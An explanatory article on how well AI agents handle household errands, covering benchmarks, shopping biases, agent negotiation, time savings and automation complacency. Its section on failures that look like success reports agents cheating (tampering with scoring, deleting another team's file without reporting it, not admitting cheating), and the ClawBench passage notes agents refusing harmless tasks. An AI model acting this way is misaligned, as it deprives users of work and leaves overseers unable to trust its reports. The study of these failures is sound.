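| Tasks passed at a minimum score of | 75% | 80% | 85% (strict) | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 75% | 55% | 34% | 12% |
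| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82% | 74% | 55% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 68% | 49% | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Sol, highest effort | 74% | 64% | 45% | 25% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 52% | 40% | 25% | 16% | 8% |

Opus 5.5 failed 35 tasks by the strict standard, but 24 of those would have passed with a minimum of 75 percent. If such a near miss takes ten minutes to fix and any other failure takes 40, the average repair takes about 19 minutes. In the boot example, halving the repair time more than doubled the gain. So a strict pass rate of 55 percent can understate an agent's value to someone who is happy to finish a decent draft.

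However, that depends on what is missing. Huang and colleagues also analysed why four of the best configurations lost points. The most common fault was a claim that the cited page did not fully support. For example, a bookstore asked for proven ways to grow its newsletter, and Opus 5.5 proposed rewarding referrals with anything from a public thank-you to store credit, although only the thank-you appeared in its source. Configurations usually lost one point for this fault, and the bookstore could still use the idea.

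Other omissions ruin the result. One user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to let to holidaymakers, and asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol wrote that the property must be legally eligible but never looked up whether the local rules allow such lets. If they don't, good demand figures do harm by encouraging the purchase. In about half of the cases where a good configuration missed an unstated need, it had found the relevant information during its research but left it out of its answer or made it easy to miss. A user can recover some of this information by asking what else the agent found.

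An agent's results also become outdated. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same finished work after 20 days, the average score had fallen from 69 to 63 percent because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. After 30 days it was 61 percent. A comparison of internet plans, for example, is best used the week the agent delivers it.

### Tasks that end with a submitted form

Most of these tasks end in a recommendation, a plan or a file. Returning boots ends in a form that the shop has to accept, which is harder to test because researchers don't want to place hundreds of real orders. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 tasks of this kind on 144 live websites, such as buying something, booking an appointment or applying for a job. A person first completed each task and marked the final request, which is the message the browser sends to the website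 when the user presses "submit". When an agent tried to send that request, software recorded and blocked it. A language model then compared the agent's work with the person's.

The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3 percent of the tasks. Qwen 3.5 completed 26 percent and GPT-5.4 only 6.5 percent. All eight models failed 68 of the tasks. Sonnet 4.6 used $7.51 of computing per task, three times the net gain from the boot return. These results date from April 2026, and several generations of models have followed.

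Many agents failed because a website identified them as automated and blocked them. Some refused harmless tasks. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation but didn't submit. Failed attempts generally involved more work than successful ones. Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 120 actions when it failed and 64 when it succeeded, partly because it kept retrying pages that had blocked it.

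For a user at home, stopping before the last click is the least troublesome of these failures. The commercial agents stop there on purpose when they buy something, and if the form is filled in correctly, the user can submit it in seconds. But if a website blocks the agent on the first page, the user has to do the whole task.

Even older agents do well on a website that doesn't block them. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus, had to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Every agent completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes, although one took up to ten minutes to book the flight. The study was designed to test whether websites can tell agents from people. Software trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements recognised all seven agents, while bot detection from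 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, caught one. Shops that don't want agents could therefore get much better at keeping them out, however capable the models become.

Agents also complete more tasks when they know the website. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, turned recordings of people browsing into short written instructions covering where to start, which fields matter and how to recognise that the task is complete. They tested Sonnet 4.6 on 152 of the ClawBench tasks. It completed 104 tasks (68 percent) with the relevant instructions and 50 tasks without them. Because the model was the same, unfamiliarity with the site explains much of what looked like a lack of ability. The results for single categories are less reliable. Without instructions, Sonnet 4.6 completed 25 percent of the daily-life tasks in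 this experiment and 44 percent in the original one, even though its overall results were nearly the same.

An earlier return to the same shop is therefore the best guide to whether an agent can return something there. The average success rate of 68 percent doesn't apply to a shop that blocks agents, and an agent that has already completed the same form five times will probably do better on it than the 33 percent average.

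### Failures that look like success

When a website blocks an agent, the user finds out and loses only the time spent giving instructions. The user can lose far more when an agent falsely reports success, as in the boot example, where the user missed a refund.

A second version of TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, with 130 newer tasks, gives an idea of how often this might happen. Its leaderboard shows that a model called Owl Alpha sent the right kind of final request to the right address on the website in 63 tasks, but the judging model confirmed that the content was also right in only 24 of them. The other 39 include the kind of error where an agent orders the right dinner but has it delivered to the wrong house. If the requests had gone through, many of those users would presumably have seen a normal confirmation page. This result comes from a single model that isn't among the leading ones, but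 it shows why "order placed" is weak evidence that an agent did what it was told.

When an agent makes an honest mistake of this kind, its report matches what it has recorded. An agent can also take a shortcut that makes a task look complete, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of attempts in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and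 finished without filing a report.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of attempts, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the maker isn't a reliable guide, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent. Anyone choosing between agents would want to know which model each one runs on and whether a cheaper plan uses a different one.

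These scenarios aren't a sample of household errands, so a rate of 8 percent doesn't mean that 8 in 100 grocery orders will involve cheating. The ranking is probably more informative than the rates. Asking the agent whether it cheated may not help. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute cheated on computer security tasks, and most wouldn't admit it. Evidence from outside the agent is more reliable, such as the shop's email about the refund or the new price on the next bill.

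### What agents pick when they shop

An agent can complete a purchase exactly as asked and still buy something poor or overpriced. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested what drives the choice, using a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The products came from eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose something suitable for a typical person. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and labels, so any consistent shift in the models' choices must come from those changes.

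Suppose a model would choose a certain product 10 percent of the time. The estimates imply that a single change would alter its chances as follows:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

For two of the models, a product's position on the page mattered about as much as the shop's endorsement. All three preferred the top row, though they favoured different columns. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose 20-dollar lamp moved from the bottom row to the top could charge about 40 dollars and sell as many. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only 17 percent.

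Sellers' wording also affected what the agent chose. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. In three quarters of cases, the rewrite had no measurable effect. In the rest, the product's share of sales often rose a lot, by up to 24 percentage points for one phone cover. The cover itself hadn't changed, so the extra sales didn't benefit buyers.

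The models also sometimes failed to choose the best of several otherwise identical listings. When one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive one about 9 percent of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29 percent of trials. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger, so these errors tend to cost little. They still matter when the gain from delegating is small. Paying 5 percent too much for a 60-dollar pair of boots costs 3 dollars, more than the net gain from having the agent return them.

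It is uncertain how far these results apply to agents now on sale. The models are from 2025, and an update to Gemini during the study switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. The shop had no product pages, and the agents had no information about the customer. The agents did much better with a clear instruction. The newest models in the study made almost no errors when told to stay within a budget or buy a certain colour or brand. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped, but adding that price came first made them more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" label.

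### When agents bargain with each other

The shop in that experiment had fixed prices. In a negotiation, the other side may also have an agent, and it may be the better one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this with its own staff in December 2025. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long second-hand market for 69 employees, each with 100 dollars to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

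Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or on the larger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got 2.68 dollars more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid 2.45 dollars less when buying, which are sizeable differences given the median price of 12 dollars. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for 38 dollars when Haiku sold it and 65 dollars when Opus did. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

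The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and it is hard to recognise a bad deal without seeing the better one you could have had. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Anthropic also asked participants to rank the results of the four markets without telling them which agent they'd had in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one, a split that could easily arise by chance.

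Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model. After Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices, such instructions had no statistically significant effect on what people paid or received.

Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers conclude that the expensive one is worth it. The participants were volunteers from a single company who traded with colleagues and spent money they had been given. Even if the results are right, they don't justify an expensive subscription for small purchases. If a plan cost 80 dollars more a month and its model saved 2.45 dollars per purchase, a user would have to make 33 purchases a month to recover the difference. A stronger agent could pay for itself in one negotiation over a used car or a rent increase, where the sums are larger, but nobody in Project Deal bargained over anything of that size.

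One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had correctly inferred his tastes from a short interview, but it had no information that he already had that snowboard. By most measures of completion, the purchase was a success, because the agent found the item, agreed on a price and closed the deal.

### Who pays the agent's provider

The poor choices described so far came from quirks of the models, but a provider might also have a reason to bias an agent's choices. A provider funded by subscriptions benefits from keeping users satisfied, whereas commissions from shops give it a reason to complete sales, preferably at the shops that pay. Suppose a shop pays 3 percent on a 600-dollar television. The provider earns 18 dollars if the user buys it, almost as much as a month's subscription. It earns nothing if the agent finds a cheaper set at a shop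 that pays no commission, or advises the user to keep the old one.

Customers of travel agents and mortgage brokers face the same problem, but an AI agent's customer sees less of the process. The provider can influence which shops the agent searches, the order in which products reach the model and the labels attached to them. Allouah and colleagues showed that order and labels alone can change the agent's choice. The effects persisted when they replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, which is how a shop might supply its catalogue directly to agents. The agent could then give plausible reasons for a choice that the ranking had largely determined.

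This argument rests on incentives and doesn't show that any current agent steers its users. OpenAI's arrangements with British retailers might not include a commission, and a Dot can also act against a shop's interests, as when it claims a refund after a price drop. A subscription business could also lose customers if they discover that its agent has been overcharging them. Still, a user can easily test for steering by asking the agent for the best price at a shop outside the provider's programme and comparing it with the price at a shop inside it.

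### The case for letting the agent shop

People aren't ideal shoppers either. Someone who needs a new washing machine by Friday may look at only the first three results and buy the one with a reassuring badge. An agent can read 50 listings without getting tired, and Allouah and colleagues expect this wider search to be a benefit of delegation. Their experiment also gives some evidence that agents resist sales tactics. A warning that only a few items remained, meant to hurry buyers, had no clear effect on two of the models and made the third less likely to choose the product. All three were less likely to choose a product if it was sponsored, and they responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do in other studies.

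A "Sponsored" label makes the agents less likely to choose a product, but advertisers usually pay for a better position too, and that can outweigh the label's effect. The study's estimates imply that if a product in the bottom row had a 10 percent chance of being chosen, moving it to the top row with the label would raise that chance to about 25 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 20 percent for GPT-4.1. The two effects nearly cancel out only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the chance would be 11 percent.

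Agents also don't always search widely, even when they can. Comparing options was one of the harder kinds of task in EverydayBench, where the best models passed only 48 percent. Asked to compare prices for one sneaker at several shops, including the brand's own, Claude Haiku 5.5 listed five offers from a single retailer. A user would easily notice that mistake, but couldn't tell from a list of five different shops that the cheapest one was missing.

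Allouah and colleagues didn't test people in the same shop, so their results don't show whether an agent or a tired person chooses better. People also favour products near the top of the page and those with a badge. The agent probably has the advantage when the user would otherwise hardly compare products and can state exact requirements, such as a washing machine under 500 dollars and no wider than 60 centimetres. Its advantage is smaller when the user knows the product well, or when the choice is a matter of taste that the user would struggle to put into words.

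## Measuring the time saved and where it goes

An agent can do a job well without saving its user time. Time saved is hard to measure because it means comparing what happened with something that didn't. For example, the executive coach Megan Roszak said her agent saved her 40 minutes with her electricity company, but she couldn't have timed this because she never made the phone calls.

### Felt time and measured time

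METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well people estimate the time AI saves them in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway on projects they knew well, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. METR then chose at random whether they could use AI for each task. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so a large difference in working time probably comes from the AI.

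The tasks took the developers 19 percent longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. A task that needed 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 but felt like 80. Fortune reported that the result surprised the researchers too. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI wrote less code themselves, but writing instructions, waiting and reading the AI's output took time. People who hand an errand to an agent do much the same, and they may remember the typing they avoided better than the time it took to check the work.

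The slowdown is probably out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) gave results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original developers 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true saving was larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those are presumably the tasks on which AI helps most. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

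AI models have improved a lot since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. But everyone in that pilot had AI, so it doesn't measure how much time either model saves over working without AI.

People's own estimates remain unreliable even if AI now saves them time. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the gap probably comes from tasks that people wouldn't have done without AI. For example, a researcher might have an AI build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that the project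 hardly needed. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

Households can also overestimate the time saved by counting work they would never have done themselves. If an agent compares 30 hotels in five minutes, its user may feel that it saved three hours, but someone who would have looked at only four hotels before booking saved perhaps 20 minutes. Comparing the other 26 helps only if it leads to a better or cheaper room.

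A large saving on individual tasks can also add little overall. METR (2026) gives an example in which Claude cuts the time for a task by 80 percent, making it five times as fast. Economists approximate the total gain in output by multiplying the affected share of work, here about 0.11, by the natural logarithm of 5, which gives only about 17 percent. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the estimated savings come from the particular requests people gave Claude. At home, if an agent can help with half an hour of daily chores and cuts that time by 80 percent, it would free 24 minutes, or about 15 percent of the time Americans spend on household work and shopping, not counting the time spent supervising it.

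### What browsing records show

Researchers can record what people do instead of relying on their impressions. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used browsing records from 2021 to 2024 for more than 200,000 American households that had let Comscore, a market research company, install tracking software on their home computers. By the end of 2024, about 16 percent of these households had used ChatGPT at home. The records cover a chatbot rather than an agent, and end well before the current agents appeared.

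Blank and colleagues had a language model sort 160,000 websites into productive, leisure and mixed use. Productive use covers shopping, education, job hunting and other tasks, while leisure includes games and social media. They compared each household's browsing in 2024 with its browsing in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

Comparing households that adopted ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but the job loss caused both. If a lottery had decided who got ChatGPT, the comparison would be fair, because people who had lost their jobs would be equally common among winners and losers. An instrumental variable is a substitute for such a lottery that makes people more likely to adopt ChatGPT but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way.

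Blank and colleagues' instrument is how well ChatGPT suited each household's browsing habits from before its release. The language model listed five main activities for each website and judged how many ChatGPT could help with. Wikipedia scored five, and Facebook and Netflix scored zero. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites scoring four or five. Among households of similar age and income in the same region, those with higher exposure were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later.

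One extra unit of exposure, on a logarithmic scale, made a household 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT and raised its leisure browsing by 2.9 percent. If ChatGPT is the only reason for the extra leisure browsing, the additional adopters must account for all of it. The estimated increase for each household that adopted is therefore 2.9 divided by 1.9, or roughly 1.5 (150 log points).

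A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm. For small changes, one log point is almost the same as one percent, but large changes compound, so an increase of 150 log points means about 4.5 times as much. The table converts the main estimates into multiples. The last column gives the 95 percent range, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Time on the home computer | Simple comparison | With the instrument | Range |
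|---|---|---|---|
| All websites | 1.7 times | 3.5 times | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Leisure | 1.5 times | 4.5 times | 1.1 to 19 |
| Productive | 1.7 times | 1.0 times | 0.4 to 2.8 |

Productive time, reported as unchanged, could therefore have fallen by more than half or almost tripled. In the simple comparison, productive browsing rose slightly more than leisure browsing, so the finding that ChatGPT shifts people towards leisure depends entirely on the instrument.

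Some evidence supports the instrument. Before ChatGPT's release, browsing in high-exposure and low-exposure households followed similar trends, and the two groups diverged mainly in 2024, when adoption was growing fastest. But exposure could still affect leisure in other ways. Study sites score high on exposure, and 2021 was a year of school closures. A teenager who spent that year on study sites may have left school by 2024 and have more time for games, with or without ChatGPT.

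Some of the estimates are also too large to take literally. For low-income households, leisure browsing rises by 453 log points, to about 93 times its previous level. At that rate, five minutes a day on leisure sites would become almost eight hours. The estimates for middle- and high-income households are much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### From browsing time to efficiency

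Even if the estimates are right, they don't directly show that ChatGPT freed any time. Productive browsing stayed the same, so the extra leisure came from more hours on the computer. In UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*, Schubert said that time online had become more attractive overall, and that one would normally expect some of the extra time to go to productive tasks. Because none did, he and his colleagues infer that ChatGPT made those tasks faster.

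The study uses rain, which keeps people indoors for reasons unrelated to AI, to estimate how much productive browsing should have grown. When rain raised total browsing by 10 percent, leisure browsing rose by about 14 percent and productive browsing by about 9 percent, so productive browsing normally grows about two-thirds as fast as leisure browsing. After households adopted ChatGPT, leisure browsing rose by 151 log points, so productive browsing should have risen by about 102, but it rose by 1. The model attributes the missing 101 log points to greater efficiency, a gain of about 176 percent.

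The lower figure of 76 percent assumes that ChatGPT also makes leisure more efficient, by half as much, and uses a middle value for how quickly extra time online loses its appeal. With other values that Blank and colleagues consider possible, the gain is as low as 1 percent.

The range of 76 to 176 percent is also what the paper calls a scaled gain, which differs from how much faster people work. In the model, people who can do a task faster also do more of it, so only part of the gain reduces the time they spend. With the preferred middle value, an efficiency gain of 100 log points reduces productive time by only about 16 log points, other things being equal. Reversing the scaling implies that productive tasks become at least 32 times as efficient, and about 500 times if leisure doesn't benefit. ChatGPT may well be that much faster for an occasional question, but not for everything a household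 does online. The calculation starts from an estimated rise in leisure that is probably much too high.

The 76 percent figure therefore should not go into the net-gain formula as the time an agent saves. The paper's most direct evidence is about what people used ChatGPT for. In the half hours when households visited ChatGPT, about 80 percent of their browsing was productive, compared with about 55 percent for similar households that never used it. People mostly used it for chores and schoolwork, which are at least tasks where it could save time.

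The records also leave out phones, so someone who moves an evening of scrolling from a phone to a laptop appears to have gained leisure. Nor do they show whether a household chose a better insurance policy or finished its tax return. Agents would make such records even harder to interpret, because an agent running in a company's data centre leaves no record on the home computer, while one that uses the household's own browser could look like a person browsing.

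The study described in Stanford's *AI's big productivity boost?* gives little support for the article's claim that ChatGPT users spent the time they saved on Instagram, Netflix and friends. Games were the only leisure category whose share of browsing clearly rose, social media hardly changed, and browsing records can't show time spent with friends. Blank says in the article that people don't seem to be using the time to learn new skills.

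### What happened with washing machines

Household appliances provide a much longer record of what people do when a chore gets faster. In an American test in the 1940s, a farm wife did her laundry by hand and then with electric appliances. Her washing time fell from about four hours to 41 minutes, and her ironing time from four and a half hours to an hour and three-quarters. The appliances saved her about six hours on one load, far more than any agent saves on a return.

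Full-time housewives didn't work shorter weeks as household technology spread. The sociologist Joann Vanek reported in 1974 that they spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained why in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Families with washing machines changed their clothes more often, and many began doing laundry at home that they used to send out. Stoves spared men and boys much of the wood chopping, but women still did the cooking. Once families had cars, shops stopped delivering, and mothers took over that work by driving to the shops.

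In 2009, the economist Valerie Ramey estimated weekly hours of home production for the whole population, including women with jobs. She found that women of prime working age did about six hours less a week in 1965 than in 1900, and a further 12 hours less by 2005. Men did 13 hours more a week in 2005 than in 1900. The average time per person rose slightly over the century, despite the washing machine, the vacuum cleaner and the microwave.

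Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu were more hopeful in *Engines of Liberation* (2005), arguing that appliances allowed married women to take paid jobs. In their economic model, better household technology accounts for more than half of the twentieth century's rise in married women's employment. But employment could also lead to appliance ownership, since a family with two incomes can more easily afford a dishwasher. To address this problem, Daniele Coen-Pirani, Alexis León and Steven Lugauer (2010) used appliance ownership among single women in the same state as an instrumental variable. They attributed about 40 percent of the rise in married women's employment during the 1960s to appliances.

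These accounts are compatible. Appliances made it possible to run a home in fewer hours, and women with jobs outside the home did so. Women who stayed at home often used the machines to do more housework. Whether faster chores freed time depended largely on whether women had other demands on their time.

Agents are unlikely to repeat the effect on employment any time soon. Saving 24 minutes a day doesn't free enough time for a job, although it could help a carer who is struggling to keep one. Cowan's pattern is the greater risk, particularly for tasks that people can do as often as they like. Suppose someone returns one purchase a month, spending 40 minutes on the website and 20 minutes packing the box and dropping it off. An agent cuts their time on the website to 10 minutes, so the return takes half an hour instead of an hour. If returns now seem so easy that the person orders more things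 to try and sends back two a month, they again spend an hour a month on returns, with 40 minutes of it spent packing and dropping off boxes.

That may still be worthwhile, because trying on more boots can lead to a better pair, just as people in the 1960s presumably liked having clean shirts. But the formula should count this as a gain in quality. Agents are more likely to save time on tasks that people do a fixed number of times, such as renewing car insurance once a year, because making these tasks easier doesn't lead people to do them more often.

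Work can also move between members of a household. If one partner used to handle the bills and the other now sets up the agent and answers its questions, the household may save time overall while the second partner loses some. Measuring only one person's time would not show this.

### Whether free time makes people happier

When an agent does free up time, the benefit depends on how people use it. The best-known evidence on paying to save time is *Buying Time Promotes Happiness* (2017) by Ashley Whillans and colleagues, which surveyed more than 6,000 people in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands. Those who paid others to do chores they disliked were more satisfied with their lives. This held after the researchers accounted for income, but people who pay for help may differ in other ways from those who don't.

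Whillans and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. They gave 60 working adults in Vancouver 40 dollars on each of two weekends, to spend on something that saved them time one weekend and on a material purchase the other. Participants reported a better mood and less time pressure on the day they bought time. With 60 people compared with themselves, an average difference is statistically significant only if it is at least a quarter of a standard deviation of the individual differences. So the measured effect wasn't tiny, but small experiments that pass this threshold tend to overstate the true effect. The experiment also measured mood on only one day for each purchase, so it is weak evidence on whether the benefit lasts through months of a subscription.

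In 2022, Whillans and Colin West reported a later experiment with working mothers in a poor district of Nairobi. Some received vouchers for services that took over unpaid housework, and others received the same value in cash. Both groups felt better than mothers who received neither, but the vouchers helped no more than the cash. These mothers had far less money than a typical subscriber to an AI agent, so cash may have mattered more to them. Still, the result is a reason to compare an agent with other things the same money could buy.

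An agent also differs from the paid help in these studies. Someone who hires a cleaner can leave the house, but someone who delegates a return to an agent has to explain it, approve the form and perhaps look for the refund two weeks later. If buying time helps mainly by reducing time pressure, those interruptions could cancel part of the benefit even when the person spends less time overall.

The benefit of saved time also seems to depend on how much free time people already have. In 2021, Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield analysed surveys of more than 35,000 Americans. Wellbeing rose with free time up to about two hours a day, then levelled off, and began to fall beyond about five hours. This is a correlation, and illness or unemployment could explain some of the unhappiness among people with a lot of free time. But it suggests that an extra 20 minutes would help a parent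 with an hour of free time a day more than it would help a retired person.

The benefit also depends on how people use the time they save. In an experiment that Hunt Allcott and colleagues published in 2020, people who left Facebook for four weeks gained about an hour a day and became slightly happier. If an agent saves someone an hour and they spend it scrolling through social media, they may gain little beyond avoiding the chore.

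## Deciding how much to check the agent's work

Users spend some of the time an agent saves them on checking its work, and they decide how much to check. If they check too little, they miss failures. In the boot example, missing one failure in ten cut the net gain from $2.50 to $0.40. But checking too much wastes time, and three minutes is worth a dollar if an hour is worth $20. Most people never make this decision deliberately. They check a new machine closely, find nothing wrong, and gradually stop.

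### Why people stop watching a machine that works

Psychologists studied this habit, automation complacency, in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers who automate a process leave the operator to watch for rare faults, which people do badly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators don't monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

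Companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Judging whether an agent has picked the best of 50 flights is similarly hard. The half-hour limit on sustained attention matters less at home, where people don't continuously watch an agent order groceries. The loss of attention after a long run of good results probably matters more.

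In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured that loss in volunteers operating a simple flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers then had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at detecting its failures. A later experiment with 12 people compared a system that was always 87.5 percent reliable with one that alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. People again monitored poorly only with the constant system, even though the gauges were now in the centre of the screen.

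When the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very well with either system. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review also concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. Errands differ from engine gauges, but the finding suggests it is better to check an agent's work in one sitting, say five minutes on Saturday with the card statement open, than to approve things while cooking.

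### When checking less is sensible

A person can miss a fault without being complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator who rarely looks at a gauge that rarely fails may be dividing attention well, and will still miss some faults. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would look and find that people look less often.

A household can use a simpler benchmark:

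> Check when chance of error × loss avoided × chance that the check catches it is greater than the cost of checking

Suppose an agent gets 2 percent of orders wrong, a check catches 80 percent of those errors, and checking takes three minutes, worth 1 dollar. For a 30-dollar grocery order, the check is worth 0.02 × 30 × 0.80, or 0.48 dollars, which is less than it costs. For a 600-dollar flight it is worth 9.60 dollars. The dividing line is a loss of 62.50 dollars, but it moves a lot with the agent's reliability and the quality of the check:

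| Agent's error rate | Smallest loss worth a 1-dollar check that catches 80% of errors | Same, if the check catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.50 | 250.00 |
| 10% | 12.50 | 50.00 |
| 45% | 2.78 | 11.11 |

The bottom row matches the failure rate of the best models on EverydayBench. With an agent that unreliable, the user should check nearly everything. Skipping checks makes sense only for tasks the agent already does well, such as repeating last week's grocery order.

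The loss avoided is what the user saves by finding a mistake now instead of later, and it often differs from the price. If the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, checking the booking that evening protects the fare just as well as checking it before payment. The user will notice a wrong brand when unpacking the groceries anyway, so checking the basket beforehand saves only the trouble of exchanging it. But if someone in the family has a nut allergy, a mistake in a 30-dollar order could cause a loss far greater than 30 dollars.

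The error rate is the hardest number to find. An agent that gets 10 percent of orders wrong still has a 12 percent chance of getting twenty in a row right, so such a run is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 2 percent, a household would need about 150 correct orders in a row. That would take almost three years of weekly shopping, and the provider would have replaced the model several times by then. The provider handles enough orders to measure the rate quickly, so a published error rate for each kind of task would help users more than their own experience can.

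This uncertainty is a reason to keep checking some orders even when a single check isn't worth the time, because the checks also help show whether the error rate has changed. Someone who samples decides in advance to inspect, for example, every fourth order, and goes back to inspecting all of them after an update, a mistake or a change of shop. A complacent user also skips most checks, but without having decided to, and doesn't check more when conditions change.

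Checking only a sample of orders also means that new problems take longer to find. Suppose an update raises the agent's error rate from 2 to 20 percent without any visible sign. A user who checks every weekly order and catches 80 percent of errors will find the first one after about six weeks on average. A user who checks every fourth order will need about 25 weeks, which is acceptable for cereal but too long for a child's medication.

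### How closely people check AI

Better AI can lead people to make worse decisions. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes a 2022 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was about 75, 85 or 99 percent accurate, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI outperformed those with the 85 percent AI. They spent more time on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with the better AI worked faster and relied on it more.

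The experiment tested an AI that only made recommendations, but it does show that a more accurate agent won't necessarily improve results by as much as its accuracy suggests, because the user may check less. This isn't a reason to choose a worse agent. The recruiters whose AI was 85 percent accurate saved time, and whether that was worth some lost accuracy depends on the value of an hour and the cost of a bad hire.

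Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested tasks closer to household use in their 2025 study *Plan-Then-Execute*. They had 248 people use an agent as a daily assistant for six tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary, but people easily put too much trust in plans that merely seemed plausible. Because the money wasn't real, participants may have checked less carefully than they would at home.

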